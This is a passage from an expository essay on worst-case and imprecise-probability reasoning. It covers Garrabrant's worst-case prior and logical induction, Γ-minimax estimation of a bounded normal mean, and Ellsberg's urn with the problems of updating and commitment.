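| A, B, "A and B" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| The other three conjunctions, at a tenth of the weight | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| All six equally | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Garrabrant's rule gives every sentence some weight, so it never reaches the extreme in the first row. For instance, the agent must assign a probability of at least 1/256 to a sentence of weight 1/8 that is true in some model, or it would do worse than if it assigned 1/2 to every sentence. But in the middle row, small weights still leave the agent with a strong and unfounded belief that A and B agree. If weight depends on length, that belief depends on which combinations of sentences the language can express briefly.

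In the first row, caution adds little to the average loss. If A and B were independent coin tosses, an agent that gave "A and B" 1/4 would lose 2.81 bits on average. The cautious agent loses 3, but it avoids a loss of 4 bits when both sentences are true. But the agent runs into trouble if it uses these numbers as beliefs. If it learns that A is true and conditions on A, it becomes certain of B, whereas if it adds A to its axioms and reapplies the rule, it gives B a probability of 1/2. Maximum entropy had the same conflict with Bayesian updating.

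Garrabrant wrote that the prior was not nearly as good as one Abram Demski had proposed earlier, and that he was posting it for its interesting properties. Demski's procedure draws sentences at random according to their weights, with no adversary, and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the kept sentences eventually include or imply it.

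Demski's prior also depends on the weights. Garrabrant compared it with the worst-case rule on three sentences, exactly one of which is true, with weight 1/2 on the first and 1/4 on each of the others. Demski's procedure gives the first sentence probability 0.375 and the worst-case rule gives it 0.397, whereas treating the three sentences symmetrically would give it 1/3. Under the worst-case rule, errors about the first sentence count twice as much as errors about either of the others, which pushes the first sentence's probability towards 1/2.

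In *Worst Case Bayes Open Problems*, Garrabrant left open whether a program could approximate the prior, and whether the prior's score is the same in every model, as the safe die forecast's expected loss was for every die in Γ. His candidate program starts by giving every sentence probability 1/2. Each time a theorem prover reports that exactly one sentence on some list is true, the program adjusts the probabilities of the sentences on that list to add up to 1, using the kind of correction that changes the score by the same amount in every model. He believed that the program would converge to the prior, given a suitable theorem prover. The total score does converge, since it rises at every step and can't exceed 0, but the individual probabilities might not, because the errors could keep moving into ever more complicated sentences.

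### Beliefs as prices

Any coherent assignment of probabilities gives every theorem a probability of 1, however long its proof. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a coherent agent must be as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. No real reasoner can meet this standard. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces it with one that a computer program can meet, by changing the adversary that the program's beliefs must withstand.

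The new adversaries are traders. On each day n, the agent posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence and must buy or sell shares in the sentence at that price. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. A trader may use any strategy that a computer can work out in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

A trader's success depends on the value of its cash and shares under every assignment of truth values that basic propositional logic can't rule out from the sentences proved so far. The trader exploits the agent if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. Someone who buys "1 + 1 = 2" every day at 50 cents does this, since the possible loss stops growing once the sentence is proved, while the profit keeps growing. A trader can even profit from sentences that the theory never decides.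 If φ and ψ are two such sentences but "φ or ψ" is provable, then ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10.

A logical inductor is an agent that no such trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one exists by constructing it. Their program lists all the traders, gives each a range of budgets, and combines their trades into those of a single firm, with less weight on traders later in the list and on larger budgets. On day n, it searches for prices at which the firm's combined trade can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever the truth turns out to be. The firm's total gain therefore never reaches $1. The budgets cap the other traders' total losses within the firm at $2, so the k-th trader, with a budget of b dollars, can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. This limit is finite for every trader but enormous for those far down the list.

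Suitable prices exist only because the traders' orders must vary continuously with the price. Suppose a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price. It would profit at every price, because the sentence would be true whenever it bought and false whenever it sold. If its orders change gradually instead, there is a price between buying and selling at which it does nothing. A logical inductor's price for such sentences approaches 50 cents.

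This requirement implies that prices converge, since otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high, and that the limiting prices are coherent. More usefully, it implies that the agent learns patterns before it can prove them. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers all inputs. The probability the agent assigns on day n to the program doing so on input n approaches 1 as n grows, even if running the program on that input would take far longer than n days. Similarly, if no method as fast as the agent's own can predict the digits of π better than chance, the agent learns to assign a 10 percent probability to a distant digit being a 7.

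The limiting prices also avoid the mistake in the toy case. They give a positive probability to every sentence that the theory doesn't refute, including "A and not B", so the agent never treats two unrelated sentences as certain to agree. But the requirement doesn't set that probability at 1/4 or any other number, and different logical inductors can converge to different values.

The guarantees don't specify how accurate the prices will be on any particular day. No computable schedule can give a day by which each theorem's price must pass a given level, because a program could use it to decide which sentences are theorems, which is impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical and note that it can't focus its computation on the questions that matter for a decision. The set of adversaries also matters here, as Γ did for the die. A trader with more computing time than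 the assumed limit might still exploit the agent, while a narrower set of traders would allow a faster program that learned fewer patterns.

### Do Dutch books assume an adversary?

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes its standard as a weaker version of the rule against Dutch books. Under Bruno de Finetti's classic version, a bookmaker can beat the agent just by knowing a logical fact that the agent doesn't, so an agent is safe only if it knows every logical truth.

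Demski used logical induction as a leading example in his 2017 post, which argued that the case for averaging relies on an adversary. He wrote that an adversarial assumption is, mathematically, just a requirement that something hold in all cases, and that Bayesians reject rules that don't average precisely because an adversary could exploit them.

One commenter replied that circular preferences are wasteful even without an adversary, and called this an "every-case" argument rather than a worst-case one. On this view, the "money pump", in which a trader leads an agent with such preferences through a cycle of trades and charges for each one, is only a vivid illustration. The agent can escape it by refusing the last trade, and standard expected utility theory concerns single choices rather than sequences of trades.

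Another commenter thought Demski had understated the difference between the two kinds of result. A Dutch book shows only that someone could take an incoherent agent's money, whereas a logical inductor protects its own reasoning. Its traders bet against any trader that gives good advice for a while and then tries to mislead. The commenter conceded that this protection is incomplete.

Garrabrant's test of incoherence supports the "every-case" reading. For any incoherent assignment, some other assignment scores better in every model, so the agent has a reason to change it even without an adversary. But the test doesn't determine which of two coherent assignments is better. To choose between them, the agent needs either a prior over the models or an adversary who picks the model.

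Demski's remark about rules that don't average also has some merit. In the first row of the table, the agent prices both "A" and "A and B" at 1/2, so a bookmaker can buy a ticket on the first and sell one on the second at no net cost. If A turns out to be false, both tickets are worthless. If A turns out to be true and the agent applies the rule afresh, the bookmaker collects 1 on the first ticket and buys back the second for 1/2. The agent's prices are coherent before and after the news, but the bookmaker can profit without risking a loss. An agent that conditioned on A instead would prevent this, but it would become certain of B.

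## Estimating a quantity from a vague prior

Statisticians often have to estimate a number from a noisy measurement when they know something about the number in advance, but too little to state a prior. Unlike the die forecaster, who had to answer before the next roll, the agent here sees a measurement before answering, so it has to choose a rule that turns every possible measurement into an estimate.

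Suppose a workshop cuts metal rods, and θ is the difference between a rod's length and the length ordered. A gauge gives a reading x, which is θ plus normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The loss from an estimate a is (a − θ)². The risk of an estimation rule at θ is its average loss over the noise when θ is the true value. Reporting x itself has a risk of 1 at every θ. A workshop whose rods are usually close to the right length can do better by shrinking the reading towards zero, but it has to decide how much to shrink it.

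### Knowing only the average square

Suppose we know only, from the workshop's records, that the average of θ² is at most τ². The credal set Γ then contains every prior that satisfies this bound. Some are bell-shaped, and others put almost all their probability on 0 and the rest on a value far from 0.

Consider first the rules that report cx for some fixed c. The error is c times the noise, minus (1 − c)θ. The noise averages zero and doesn't depend on θ, so the risk is c² + (1 − c)²θ². Averaged over any prior in Γ, this is at most

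c² + (1 − c)²τ².

The expression is smallest when c = τ²/(1 + τ²), and its value there is also τ²/(1 + τ²).

The linear rule is Γ-minimax even when nonlinear rules are allowed. Suppose θ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², which belongs to Γ. The posterior then has mean xτ²/(1 + τ²) and variance τ²/(1 + τ²). The posterior mean minimises expected squared error, so no rule can have an expected loss below τ²/(1 + τ²) against this prior. The linear rule's expected loss is at most τ²/(1 + τ²) for every prior in Γ, so no rule has a lower worst-case expected loss, and the normal prior is least favourable.

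With τ² = 1, the workshop reports x/2, and its expected loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.5, half that of the raw reading. If every rod is perfect, the expected loss is 0.25, while someone who knew this would lose nothing. If every rod is off by 3, which breaks the assumption, the expected loss is 2.5, much worse than the raw reading's 1.

Even if Γ is moderately wrong, the rule has a lower expected loss than the raw reading as long as the true average of θ² is below 1 + 2τ², which is 3 here. A workshop that doubts its records can set τ² to 2 and report 2x/3. Its expected loss is then 0.56 instead of 0.5 if the true average of θ² is 1, and 1.44 instead of 2.5 if every rod is off by 3.

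### A firm limit on the number

Suppose an inspector has discarded every rod that is off by more than m, so θ must lie between −m and m. The average of θ² is at most m², so the linear rule with τ² = m² still guarantees m²/(1 + m²). But the normal prior extends beyond these limits, so it is no longer in Γ, and a better rule is possible.

Casella and Strawderman (1981), in *Estimating a Bounded Normal Mean*, found that rule for narrow intervals. It is the best response to a prior that puts probability one half on −m and one half on m. After a reading of x, the odds of m against −m are

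exp(−(x − m)²/2) / exp(−(x + m)²/2) = exp(2mx),

so the posterior mean is

m × (exp(2mx) − 1) / (exp(2mx) + 1) = m·tanh(mx).

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the estimate always stays within the interval. When m is at most about 1.057, the rule's risk is largest at the two ends, so no prior on the interval gives the rule a larger expected loss than the two-point prior does. The rule and that prior therefore form a saddle point.

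| Rule | Risk at θ = 0 | Risk at θ = 1 | Risk at θ = 2 | Risk at θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Report x/2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| Report tanh(x), for m = 1 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 4.12 |

For m = 1, the guarantee falls from 0.5 to 0.45. In exchange, the workshop's loss is higher when the rods are nearly perfect, and much higher if the inspector has let through a rod that is off by 3.

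For wider intervals, the two-point prior is no longer least favourable. At m = 1.5, the rule built on it has a risk of 1.22 in the middle of the interval, worse than the raw reading, so moving some of the prior's probability to zero makes it less favourable. Casella and Strawderman also gave conditions under which a three-point prior is least favourable. Dou and van Eeden (2009) report in *Comparisons of the Performances of Estimators of a Bounded Normal Mean* that these conditions hold for m between 1.4 and 1.6. At m = 1.5, the rule built on the three-point prior has a risk of at most about 0.58.

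Outside such ranges someone has to compute the rule numerically, and the improvement over the best linear rule is limited. *Approximate Minimax Estimation of a Bounded Normal Mean via Stochastic Mirror Ascent* (Montiel Olea and Zubova, 2026) states that the linear rule's worst-case risk is never more than 25 percent above the minimum. The paper's algorithm reduces that risk by 6 to 18 percent for m between 1 and 4. It took about 45 seconds at m = 1.6, where the reduction was largest, and two hours at m = 3.

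Montiel Olea and Zubova apply it to a problem in macroeconomics. Economists have two common ways to estimate how output responds to a shock such as a tax change: one is nearly unbiased but noisy, and the other is more precise but may be biased. The difference between the two estimates, suitably scaled, is a noisy measurement of the bias, and m comes from an assumed limit on how wrong the precise method's model can be. Montiel Olea and Zubova allowed the model's errors to explain at most 1 percent of the residual variance. With about 270 observations, this makes m about 1.6, and the best linear rule already puts roughly 70 percent of the weight on the noisy estimate, even though the 1 percent limit seems generous to the precise method. The computed rule also stayed close to the noisy estimate in all four studies they re-examined.

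### Why nobody should believe the least favourable prior

A person who really believed the two-point prior for m = 1 would be certain that no rod is within 0.9 of the right length. Suppose this person measures one rod a hundred times and the readings average 0.1. Anyone else would conclude that θ is close to 0.1. This person multiplies the odds for each reading, gets odds of exp(20), or nearly 500 million to one, in favour of 1 over −1, and concludes that the rod is off by 1.

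The minimax rule for a hundred readings does not have this flaw, because it comes from a different prior. The average of a hundred readings has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the same interval is twenty standard deviations wide. For wide intervals, the least favourable prior spreads over many points. *Fisher Information and Support Complexity of Gaussian Mixtures* (Barletta and Dytso, 2026) proves that the number of points grows at least a little faster than the interval's width, and that no single point keeps a large share of the probability. As the interval widens, the prior's overall shape approaches a squared cosine, highest in the middle and zero at the ends.

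So a better gauge moves the least favourable prior from the ends of the interval to its middle, although the rods are the same. A belief about the rods could not depend on the gauge in this way. The prior describes where in the interval the estimator is most vulnerable to error with this particular gauge, and it has little use beyond finding the cautious rule.

Including implausible priors also makes the guarantee worse than necessary. Suppose the workshop makes the mild and believable assumption that errors are symmetric around zero and that small ones are at least as common as large ones. Every such prior on the interval from −1 to 1 is a mixture of uniform distributions centred on zero, so the average of θ² is at most 1/3. The linear rule for τ² = 1/3 is x/4, which guarantees an average loss of at most 0.25, compared with 0.45 without the assumption.

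### Berger's criticisms and other ways to draw Γ

The statistician James Berger accepted that a single exact prior implies more knowledge than people have, but he had several objections to Γ-minimax. One is that the answer may depend on priors that nobody considers reasonable, as it did for the two-point prior. Another concerns sets of priors defined by moments, such as the average of θ², because moments depend heavily on the tails of a distribution, the part people know least about.

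His textbook makes the point by comparing a normal prior with a Cauchy prior, which has much heavier tails. If the two have the same median and quartiles, someone describing their beliefs could hardly tell which one fits. Yet after a reading of 10, a standard normal prior gives an estimate of 5, while the matching Cauchy prior gives about 9.8. The Cauchy estimate is more sensible, since the gauge is almost never wrong by 5. The Γ-minimax rule for τ² = 1 still gives 5, because values of θ as large as 10 have a probability of at most 1 in 100 under any prior in Γ, and errors that rare add little to the average. But a small average error doesn't make 5 a better estimate once the reading is 10.

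Berger preferred to look for procedures that are robust by construction, and in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* he counts flat-tailed priors among them. His earlier paper *A Robust Generalized Bayes Estimator and Confidence Region* constructs an estimator for several normal means at once. The estimator does much better than the raw readings if the stated prior mean and covariance are right, and is still safe if they are wrong.

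A different choice of Γ can achieve something similar. A contamination class starts from a base prior and lets a fraction ε of the probability go anywhere at all. Take a standard normal base and ε = 0.1. Reporting x/2 now has no guarantee, because its loss grows without limit as the contaminating 10 percent moves further out. Suppose that the workshop still halves the reading, but never moves it by more than 1, so that a reading of 10 becomes 9. The risk of this rule is always below 2, and its expected loss under the base prior is 0.53, so its expected loss anywhere in the class is at most 0.68. If the base prior is exactly right, the limit on shrinking costs only 0.03. (Bradley Efron and Carl Morris proposed rules of this kind in 1971.)

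Limits on quantiles are easier to state than limits on moments. Workshop participants might say that θ lies within 2 of zero with at least 95 percent probability. However, Γ then includes priors that put the other 5 percent a million units away, and priors that put the first 95 percent exactly at the edge of that range. The contamination class avoids the second problem because it keeps the shape of the base prior, but someone has to supply and defend that base prior.

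### Choosing before the reading or after it

Berger's remaining objection concerns timing. The Γ-minimax rule limits an average over all possible readings. Once the agent has a particular reading, it could instead update every prior in Γ and choose the estimate whose largest posterior expected loss is smallest. The two procedures give the same answer for a single prior. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) points out that they generally don't for sets of priors, so an agent that plans with the first procedure and recalculates with the second will change its mind when the data arrive.

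Fixing a rule in advance and re-solving after the reading can give different answers. Suppose the workshop is sure that its errors are normal with mean 0, and knows only that their variance v is at most 1. The rule fixed in advance is still x/2, because the least favourable prior from before, with v = 1, is still in the set. Suppose the gauge then reads 4. For a given v, the posterior mean is 4v/(1 + v), which ranges from 0 to 2, and the posterior variance is v/(1 + v). For any estimate a, the expected loss is largest at one of the two extremes. It is a² if v = 0, and 0.5 + (a − 2)² if v = 1. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at a = 1.125, so a workshop that re-solves after the reading reports 1.125 instead of 2.

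A third method measures regret. Savage's hindsight regret equals the loss here, because the best estimate in hindsight is θ itself, which has zero loss. Posterior regret uses a weaker standard, the best estimate available to someone who holds a given prior and has seen the same reading. *Intrinsic posterior regret gamma-minimax estimation* shows that the safest choice has equal regret against the lowest and highest such estimates. Under squared error this choice is their midpoint, so the workshop reports 1.

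| Method | Estimate after a reading of 4 | Expected loss over all readings if v = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule fixed in advance | 2 | 0.50 |
| Re-solved after the reading | 1.125 | 0.54 |
| Posterior regret | 1 | 0.63 |

The two later methods shrink more because they still treat v = 0, where every rod is perfect, as a serious possibility. A reading of 4 is about 39 times less likely if v = 0 than if v = 1, but updating each prior separately ignores this because it treats each prior as if it were certainly correct. The rule fixed in advance accounts for it, because a prior under which readings of 4 almost never occur has little effect on how the rule should handle them.

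This weakness disappears in some applications. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) applies the after-the-data rule to a problem where the data can narrow down some features of the economy but can never reveal others. It keeps a single prior for the features the data can narrow down and takes the worst case only over the rest. All the priors in such a set predict the data equally well, so the data give no reason to discount any of them. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) notes that the after-the-data rule is also often easier to solve, although statisticians who write "Gamma minimax" overwhelmingly mean the rule fixed in advance.

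### When nobody can write down the prior

The subtitle of *Γ-Minimax* recommends the method to "conservative robust Bayesians", and the usual defence is that it is a compromise for agents who can't state a single prior. This defence is only modestly convincing in the rod example, because a workshop could pick a heavy-tailed prior and get sensible answers. It is stronger when the unknown is so complicated that no one could state a full prior.

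Qiu and Luedtke (2020), in *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge*, study such a problem from ecology. A biologist has classified 100 organisms and wants to predict how many new species the next 200 will add. A Bayesian would need a prior over the number of species and over how common each one is. Qiu and Luedtke's method needs only a range for the average number of new species, and a wider range that has at least a 95 percent chance of containing the actual number.

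Two competing programs compute the rule. One adjusts a neural network that makes the predictions, starting from the average of two existing methods. The other shifts probability among thousands of possible populations, within the limits of Γ, towards those on which the network does badly. It periodically adds new populations that are hard to predict and consistent with the stated ranges.

They tested the result on a simulated population based on a real survey of 188 species, for which the right answer averages 48.

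| Method | Range for the prior mean | 95 percent range | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ-minimax, strong information | 45 to 50 | 40 to 55 | 22 |
| Γ-minimax, weak information | 40 to 55 | 30 to 65 | 56 |
| Γ-minimax, almost no information | 35 to 60 | 20 to 75 | 76 |
| Shen and colleagues' method | none | none | 146 |
| Orlitsky and colleagues' method | none | none | 265 |

Even the vaguest ranges cut the squared error to about half that of the better existing method. The typical error falls from 12 species to 9, and to 5 with strong information.

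Two features of the test favour the cautious rule. First, the existing methods used no prior information, and the test included no Bayesian estimator with a single rough prior, so the gain may come more from the information than from the caution. Second, all three pairs of ranges contain the true value of 48, close to the middle. The rod that was off by 3 showed how much a wrong limit can worsen an estimate. An ecologist whose ranges were too low could expect a similar loss of accuracy, which this experiment didn't measure.

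## Betting on an urn of unknown colours

In the rod workshop, an agent that recalculated after reading the gauge gave a different estimate from one that had fixed its rule in advance. When an agent is betting, recalculating like this can lose it money whatever the outcome. The standard example is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961.

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion that the agent doesn't know. Someone will draw one ball, and a ticket pays 9 if the ball is a colour listed on it. The agent first chooses between a ticket on red and a ticket on black, and then between a ticket on "black or yellow" and a ticket on "red or yellow".

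| Ticket pays 9 on | Expected payoff with no black balls | Expected payoff with 60 black balls | Expected payoff at one third per colour | Smallest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Black | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Red or yellow | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both choices. The first implies that red is more probable than black, and the second implies the opposite, since yellow counts equally for both bets. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately. He tried the choices on leading theorists. Some, such as Paul Samuelson, chose consistently with a set of probabilities. Leonard Savage did not, and so violated his own axioms.

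The relevant axiom is Savage's sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same payoff in some event, changing that shared payoff should not change which act is better. Both tickets in the first pair pay nothing on yellow. Raising that payoff to 9 for both produces the second pair, so someone who prefers red in the first pair should prefer "red or yellow" in the second.

### One credal set, two kinds of caution

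The credal set Γ contains every distribution that gives red one third and divides the other two thirds between black and yellow in any way. Under log loss, the safest forecast is one third for each colour, by the same argument as for the loaded die. Its expected loss is 1.58 bits whatever the urn contains. An agent that bets using these probabilities is indifferent between the tickets in each pair.

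The maximin expected utility rule is Γ-minimax stated in terms of rewards instead of losses. The agent picks the act with the largest minimum expected payoff over Γ. It therefore picks red from the first pair and "black or yellow" from the second, as Ellsberg's subjects did.

Both agents guard against the same Γ, but an adversary can hurt them in different ways. A forecaster who gives either black or yellow a low probability scores badly if that colour is common, so the safest forecast lies in the middle. The holder of a black ticket is hurt only by a shortage of black balls. The forecast of one third protects against bad forecasting scores, but an agent that uses it to choose tickets has no protection against an unfavourable urn.

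The rule also differs from plain maximin, which is based only on the payoff after the draw. Every ticket can pay either 9 or nothing, so all tickets are equal under plain maximin. Ellsberg proposed a compromise that values each ticket at a weighted average of its expected payoff under the agent's best estimate and its smallest expected payoff over Γ. With equal weights and a best estimate of one third per colour, the black ticket is worth 1.5 and the red ticket is still worth 3.

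Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, showed which principles an agent has to give up to follow the maximin rule. One is the independence axiom of standard expected utility theory, which requires an agent that prefers one act to another to keep that preference when a coin toss may replace both acts with the same third act. Suppose the third act is a ticket on yellow. Tossing a coin between red and yellow guarantees an expected payoff of only 1.5, because the urn may have no yellow balls. Tossing a coin between black and yellow guarantees 3, because fewer balls of one colour means more of the other. So a maximin agent that prefers red to black reverses its preference when the coin toss is added, which violates the axiom.

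Gilboa and Schmeidler keep independence only for cases where the third act has the same payoff in every state. They replace the rest with an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which says that if an agent is indifferent between two acts, it must like a mixture of them at least as much. For example, the maximin agent values the black and yellow tickets at 0 each and the coin toss between them at 3. The remaining axioms, which are less controversial, require that the agent can rank all acts consistently, that its ranking has no sudden jumps, and that it never ranks an act below another that is no better in any state.

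Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent obeys these axioms exactly when it acts as if it maximised its smallest expected utility over some closed, convex set of probability distributions. Unless the agent is indifferent between all options, its choices determine the set. The set need not contain every distribution that the evidence allows. For example, an agent that acts as if the urn held between 20 and 40 black balls would also choose as Ellsberg's subjects did.

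### What happens when the agent learns something

Suppose the agent holds a "black or yellow" ticket and learns that the drawn ball is not yellow. The agent updates each distribution in Γ by Bayes' rule. If the urn has no black balls, the ball is certainly red. If it has sixty, the probability of red is one third. So the agent's probability for red now ranges from 1/3 to 1, and its probability for black from 0 to 2/3. A red ticket has a smallest expected payoff of 3, while the agent's own ticket, which can now win only on black, has a smallest expected payoff of 0, so the agent wants to switch to red.

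Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, show how this can lead an agent to make choices that leave it worse off in every state. Suppose the agent starts with a "red or yellow" ticket. A dealer who knows nothing about the urn offers to exchange it for "black or yellow" at a fee of 1, and the agent accepts because its smallest expected payoff rises from 3 to 5. If the ball is not yellow, the dealer offers to exchange black for red at another fee of 1, and the agent accepts again. It now has the ticket it started with and has paid 2. If the ball is yellow, the agent wins 9, as it would have with its first ticket, but has paid 1.

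An agent that foresees its own reversal can avoid the dealer, but it would pay up to 3 not to hear free information. If it must choose its final ticket before the announcement, it can have "black or yellow", worth 6. If it can choose afterwards, it knows it will pick red when the ball isn't yellow, so in effect it holds "red or yellow", worth 3.

An agent with a single prior never has a reason to do this, because it can always ignore the news and will act on it only if doing so is better in expectation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, trace this result to Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good and point out that it conflicts with dilation, in which every possible outcome of an observation makes a probability less precise.

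The coin toss between black and yellow is an example of dilation. Suppose a ticket pays 9 on black if the coin lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. Before the toss, its chance of winning is exactly one third for every possible urn. After heads, its chance is the proportion of black balls, which may be anything from 0 to 2/3. After tails, it is the proportion of yellow balls, which has the same range. A maximin agent would pay nearly 3 for the ticket before the toss and would sell it for almost nothing afterwards, however the coin lands. (The announcement about the ball is not quite dilation, since "yellow" would make the probability of red exactly zero.)

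Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, consider dilation quite reasonable in such cases and attribute the problem to combining it with minimax decisions. They explain the change of mind with two games against a bookmaker. In the first, the bookmaker chooses a distribution from Γ before anyone sees the evidence, and the agent should fix a plan in advance. In the second, the bookmaker chooses after seeing the evidence, and the agent should update each distribution and then decide by the worst case. An agent that plans for the first game and then recalculates as if playing the second will appear inconsistent.

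*When Ignorance is Bliss*, an earlier paper by Grünwald and Halpern, shows that an agent can make worse decisions by updating on an observation than by ignoring it, if it doesn't know how the observation relates to what it is trying to predict. Suppose a doctor knows that 10 percent of patients have a disease and sees a test result whose connection with the disease is unknown. Updating each distribution consistent with that knowledge leaves the probability of disease anywhere from 0 to 1, whichever result appears. A doctor who then minimises the worst-case chance of a wrong diagnosis tosses a coin and is wrong half the time, while one who ignores the test and always diagnoses "healthy" is wrong 10 percent of the time.

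### Three remedies and their costs

The agent can commit to its plan, for instance by giving a broker a binding order to keep the "black or yellow" ticket. This preserves the guaranteed 6 and makes the announcement harmless. But the agent has to work out a plan for every possible piece of news in advance, and must keep to it even when another choice looks better under its updated probabilities. A Bayesian can wait for the news and then solve only the problem that remains.

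If it can't commit to a plan, the agent may prefer not to hear the news. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that a statistician who refuses to look at free data should be embarrassed. The economist Marciano Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad* (2009), replies that such an agent gives up information in order to commit itself, not because it dislikes information. He changes the example so that the news is useful. In the urn version, the agent can choose only "red or yellow" or black before the announcement, but if it waits, it can choose a new ticket for each announcement. Without the news, it can guarantee 3. With the news and a binding plan to choose black unless the ball is yellow, it can guarantee 6. With the news but no binding plan, it will switch to red and can again guarantee only 3. Being unable to commit therefore cancels the 3 that the news would have added.

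Siniscalchi's title refers to three things a theory can't do all at once: allow every kind of aversion to unknown probabilities, make choices depend only on what is still possible, and make agents follow their own plans.

A second remedy restricts Γ. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that reversals disappear if Γ is "rectangular". A rectangular Γ contains every distribution formed by taking the probabilities of the possible announcements from one member and the probabilities after each announcement from another. Grünwald and Halpern show that updating each distribution in a rectangular Γ leads to the same decisions as planning ahead, provided every distribution gives every observation positive probability. Siniscalchi reports that economists have used this remedy most.

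In Ellsberg's example, an urn with no yellow balls gives probability 1 that the ball isn't yellow, and an urn with no black balls gives probability 1 that a non-yellow ball is red. Combining these two probabilities gives an urn with only red balls. If Γ has to include this urn, the guaranteed value of "black or yellow" falls from 6 to 0, and the agent prefers "red or yellow" from the start. It avoids the reversal by guarding against an urn that it knows is impossible. Shrinking Γ doesn't help either. If every combination must give red a probability of exactly one third, only a single distribution can remain, and the agent ranks bets by their ordinary expected value.

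The original Γ is rectangular for some other announcements, such as whether the ball is red. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should give an answer for any news, not only for news that makes Γ rectangular.

Under the third remedy, the agent changes how it updates. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed discarding the distributions that would make the agent abandon its plan. An agent holding a "black or yellow" ticket would discard the urns with fewer than 15 black balls. After it learns that the ball is not yellow, the probabilities of red and black then both range from 1/3 to 2/3, so the agent is content to keep its ticket.

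The drawback is that an agent's beliefs depend on its past payoffs as well as on the evidence. Suppose an agent can pay a fee to add a prize of 9 on yellow to whichever ticket it later chooses. If the fee is below 3, it pays and plans to bet on black, and if the fee is higher, it declines and plans to bet on red. Once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, the extra prize is worthless. Yet it bets on black if it has paid and on red if it hasn't, even though the evidence and the tickets on offer are the same. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this honouring a sunk cost. Siniscalchi doesn't find their example compelling, since the method is meant to make beliefs depend on context, but he shares some of their misgivings. The infra-Bayesian update, designed for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true environment, also tracks payoffs in possibilities that the evidence has ruled out.

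Commitment seems the best of the three remedies for this urn. Nobody refills the urn after the announcement, so the first of Grünwald and Halpern's games describes it better. The other two remedies distort what the agent knows about the balls.

### Is the preference for red a mistake?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the choices people make in Ellsberg's experiment as a useful habit misapplied. People who offer bets outside a laboratory often know something about the odds or can influence them, so it is sensible to avoid the side they could rig. Subjects keep this habit even when nobody has rigged the urn and there is no reason for it. If a better-informed opponent is present, Al-Najjar and Weinstein would add the opponent to the model rather than change the decision rule.

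Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reached a similar conclusion in *Knightian uncertainty* (2014). Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty for which an agent has no basis for assigning precise probabilities. Soares argues that the maximin rule doesn't even provide the caution that makes it attractive, and illustrates this with a game in which an agent faces one of two boxes, without knowing which, and must open drawer A or B.

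| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,300 (average +$3) | Gain $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,500 (average +$5) | Gain $10 |

If an agent using the maximin rule has no probabilities for the boxes but trusts the odds inside them, it compares $3 with $2 and chooses drawer A. It then loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. An agent that gave the boxes equal probability would choose drawer B. Soares concludes that an agent following the maximin rule is defensive about only one kind of uncertainty and gambles freely with the rest.

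The example depends on treating dollars as utility. Soares holds that caution belongs in the utilities, where a loss of $1,000 can count for far more than a gain of the same size. A maximin agent can use such utilities too, and would then choose drawer B. So the game shows that maximin doesn't replace an aversion to large losses, but not that the two are incompatible. Utilities can't explain the choices in Ellsberg's urn, because every ticket there pays either 9 or nothing. An averaging agent that assigns probability one third to each colour is therefore indifferent within each pair, however it values money. Soares considers that indifference correct when nothing suggests a hostile urn.

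Soares's broader objection is that "you can't maximize the actual worst case in any reasonably complex system". Any act in such a system might end in catastrophe, because the bet might be a lie or the laws of physics might be about to change. If every act has the same worst case, the rule can't rank them. The rule is usable only if someone limits which uncertainties count, and he considers any such limit arbitrary.

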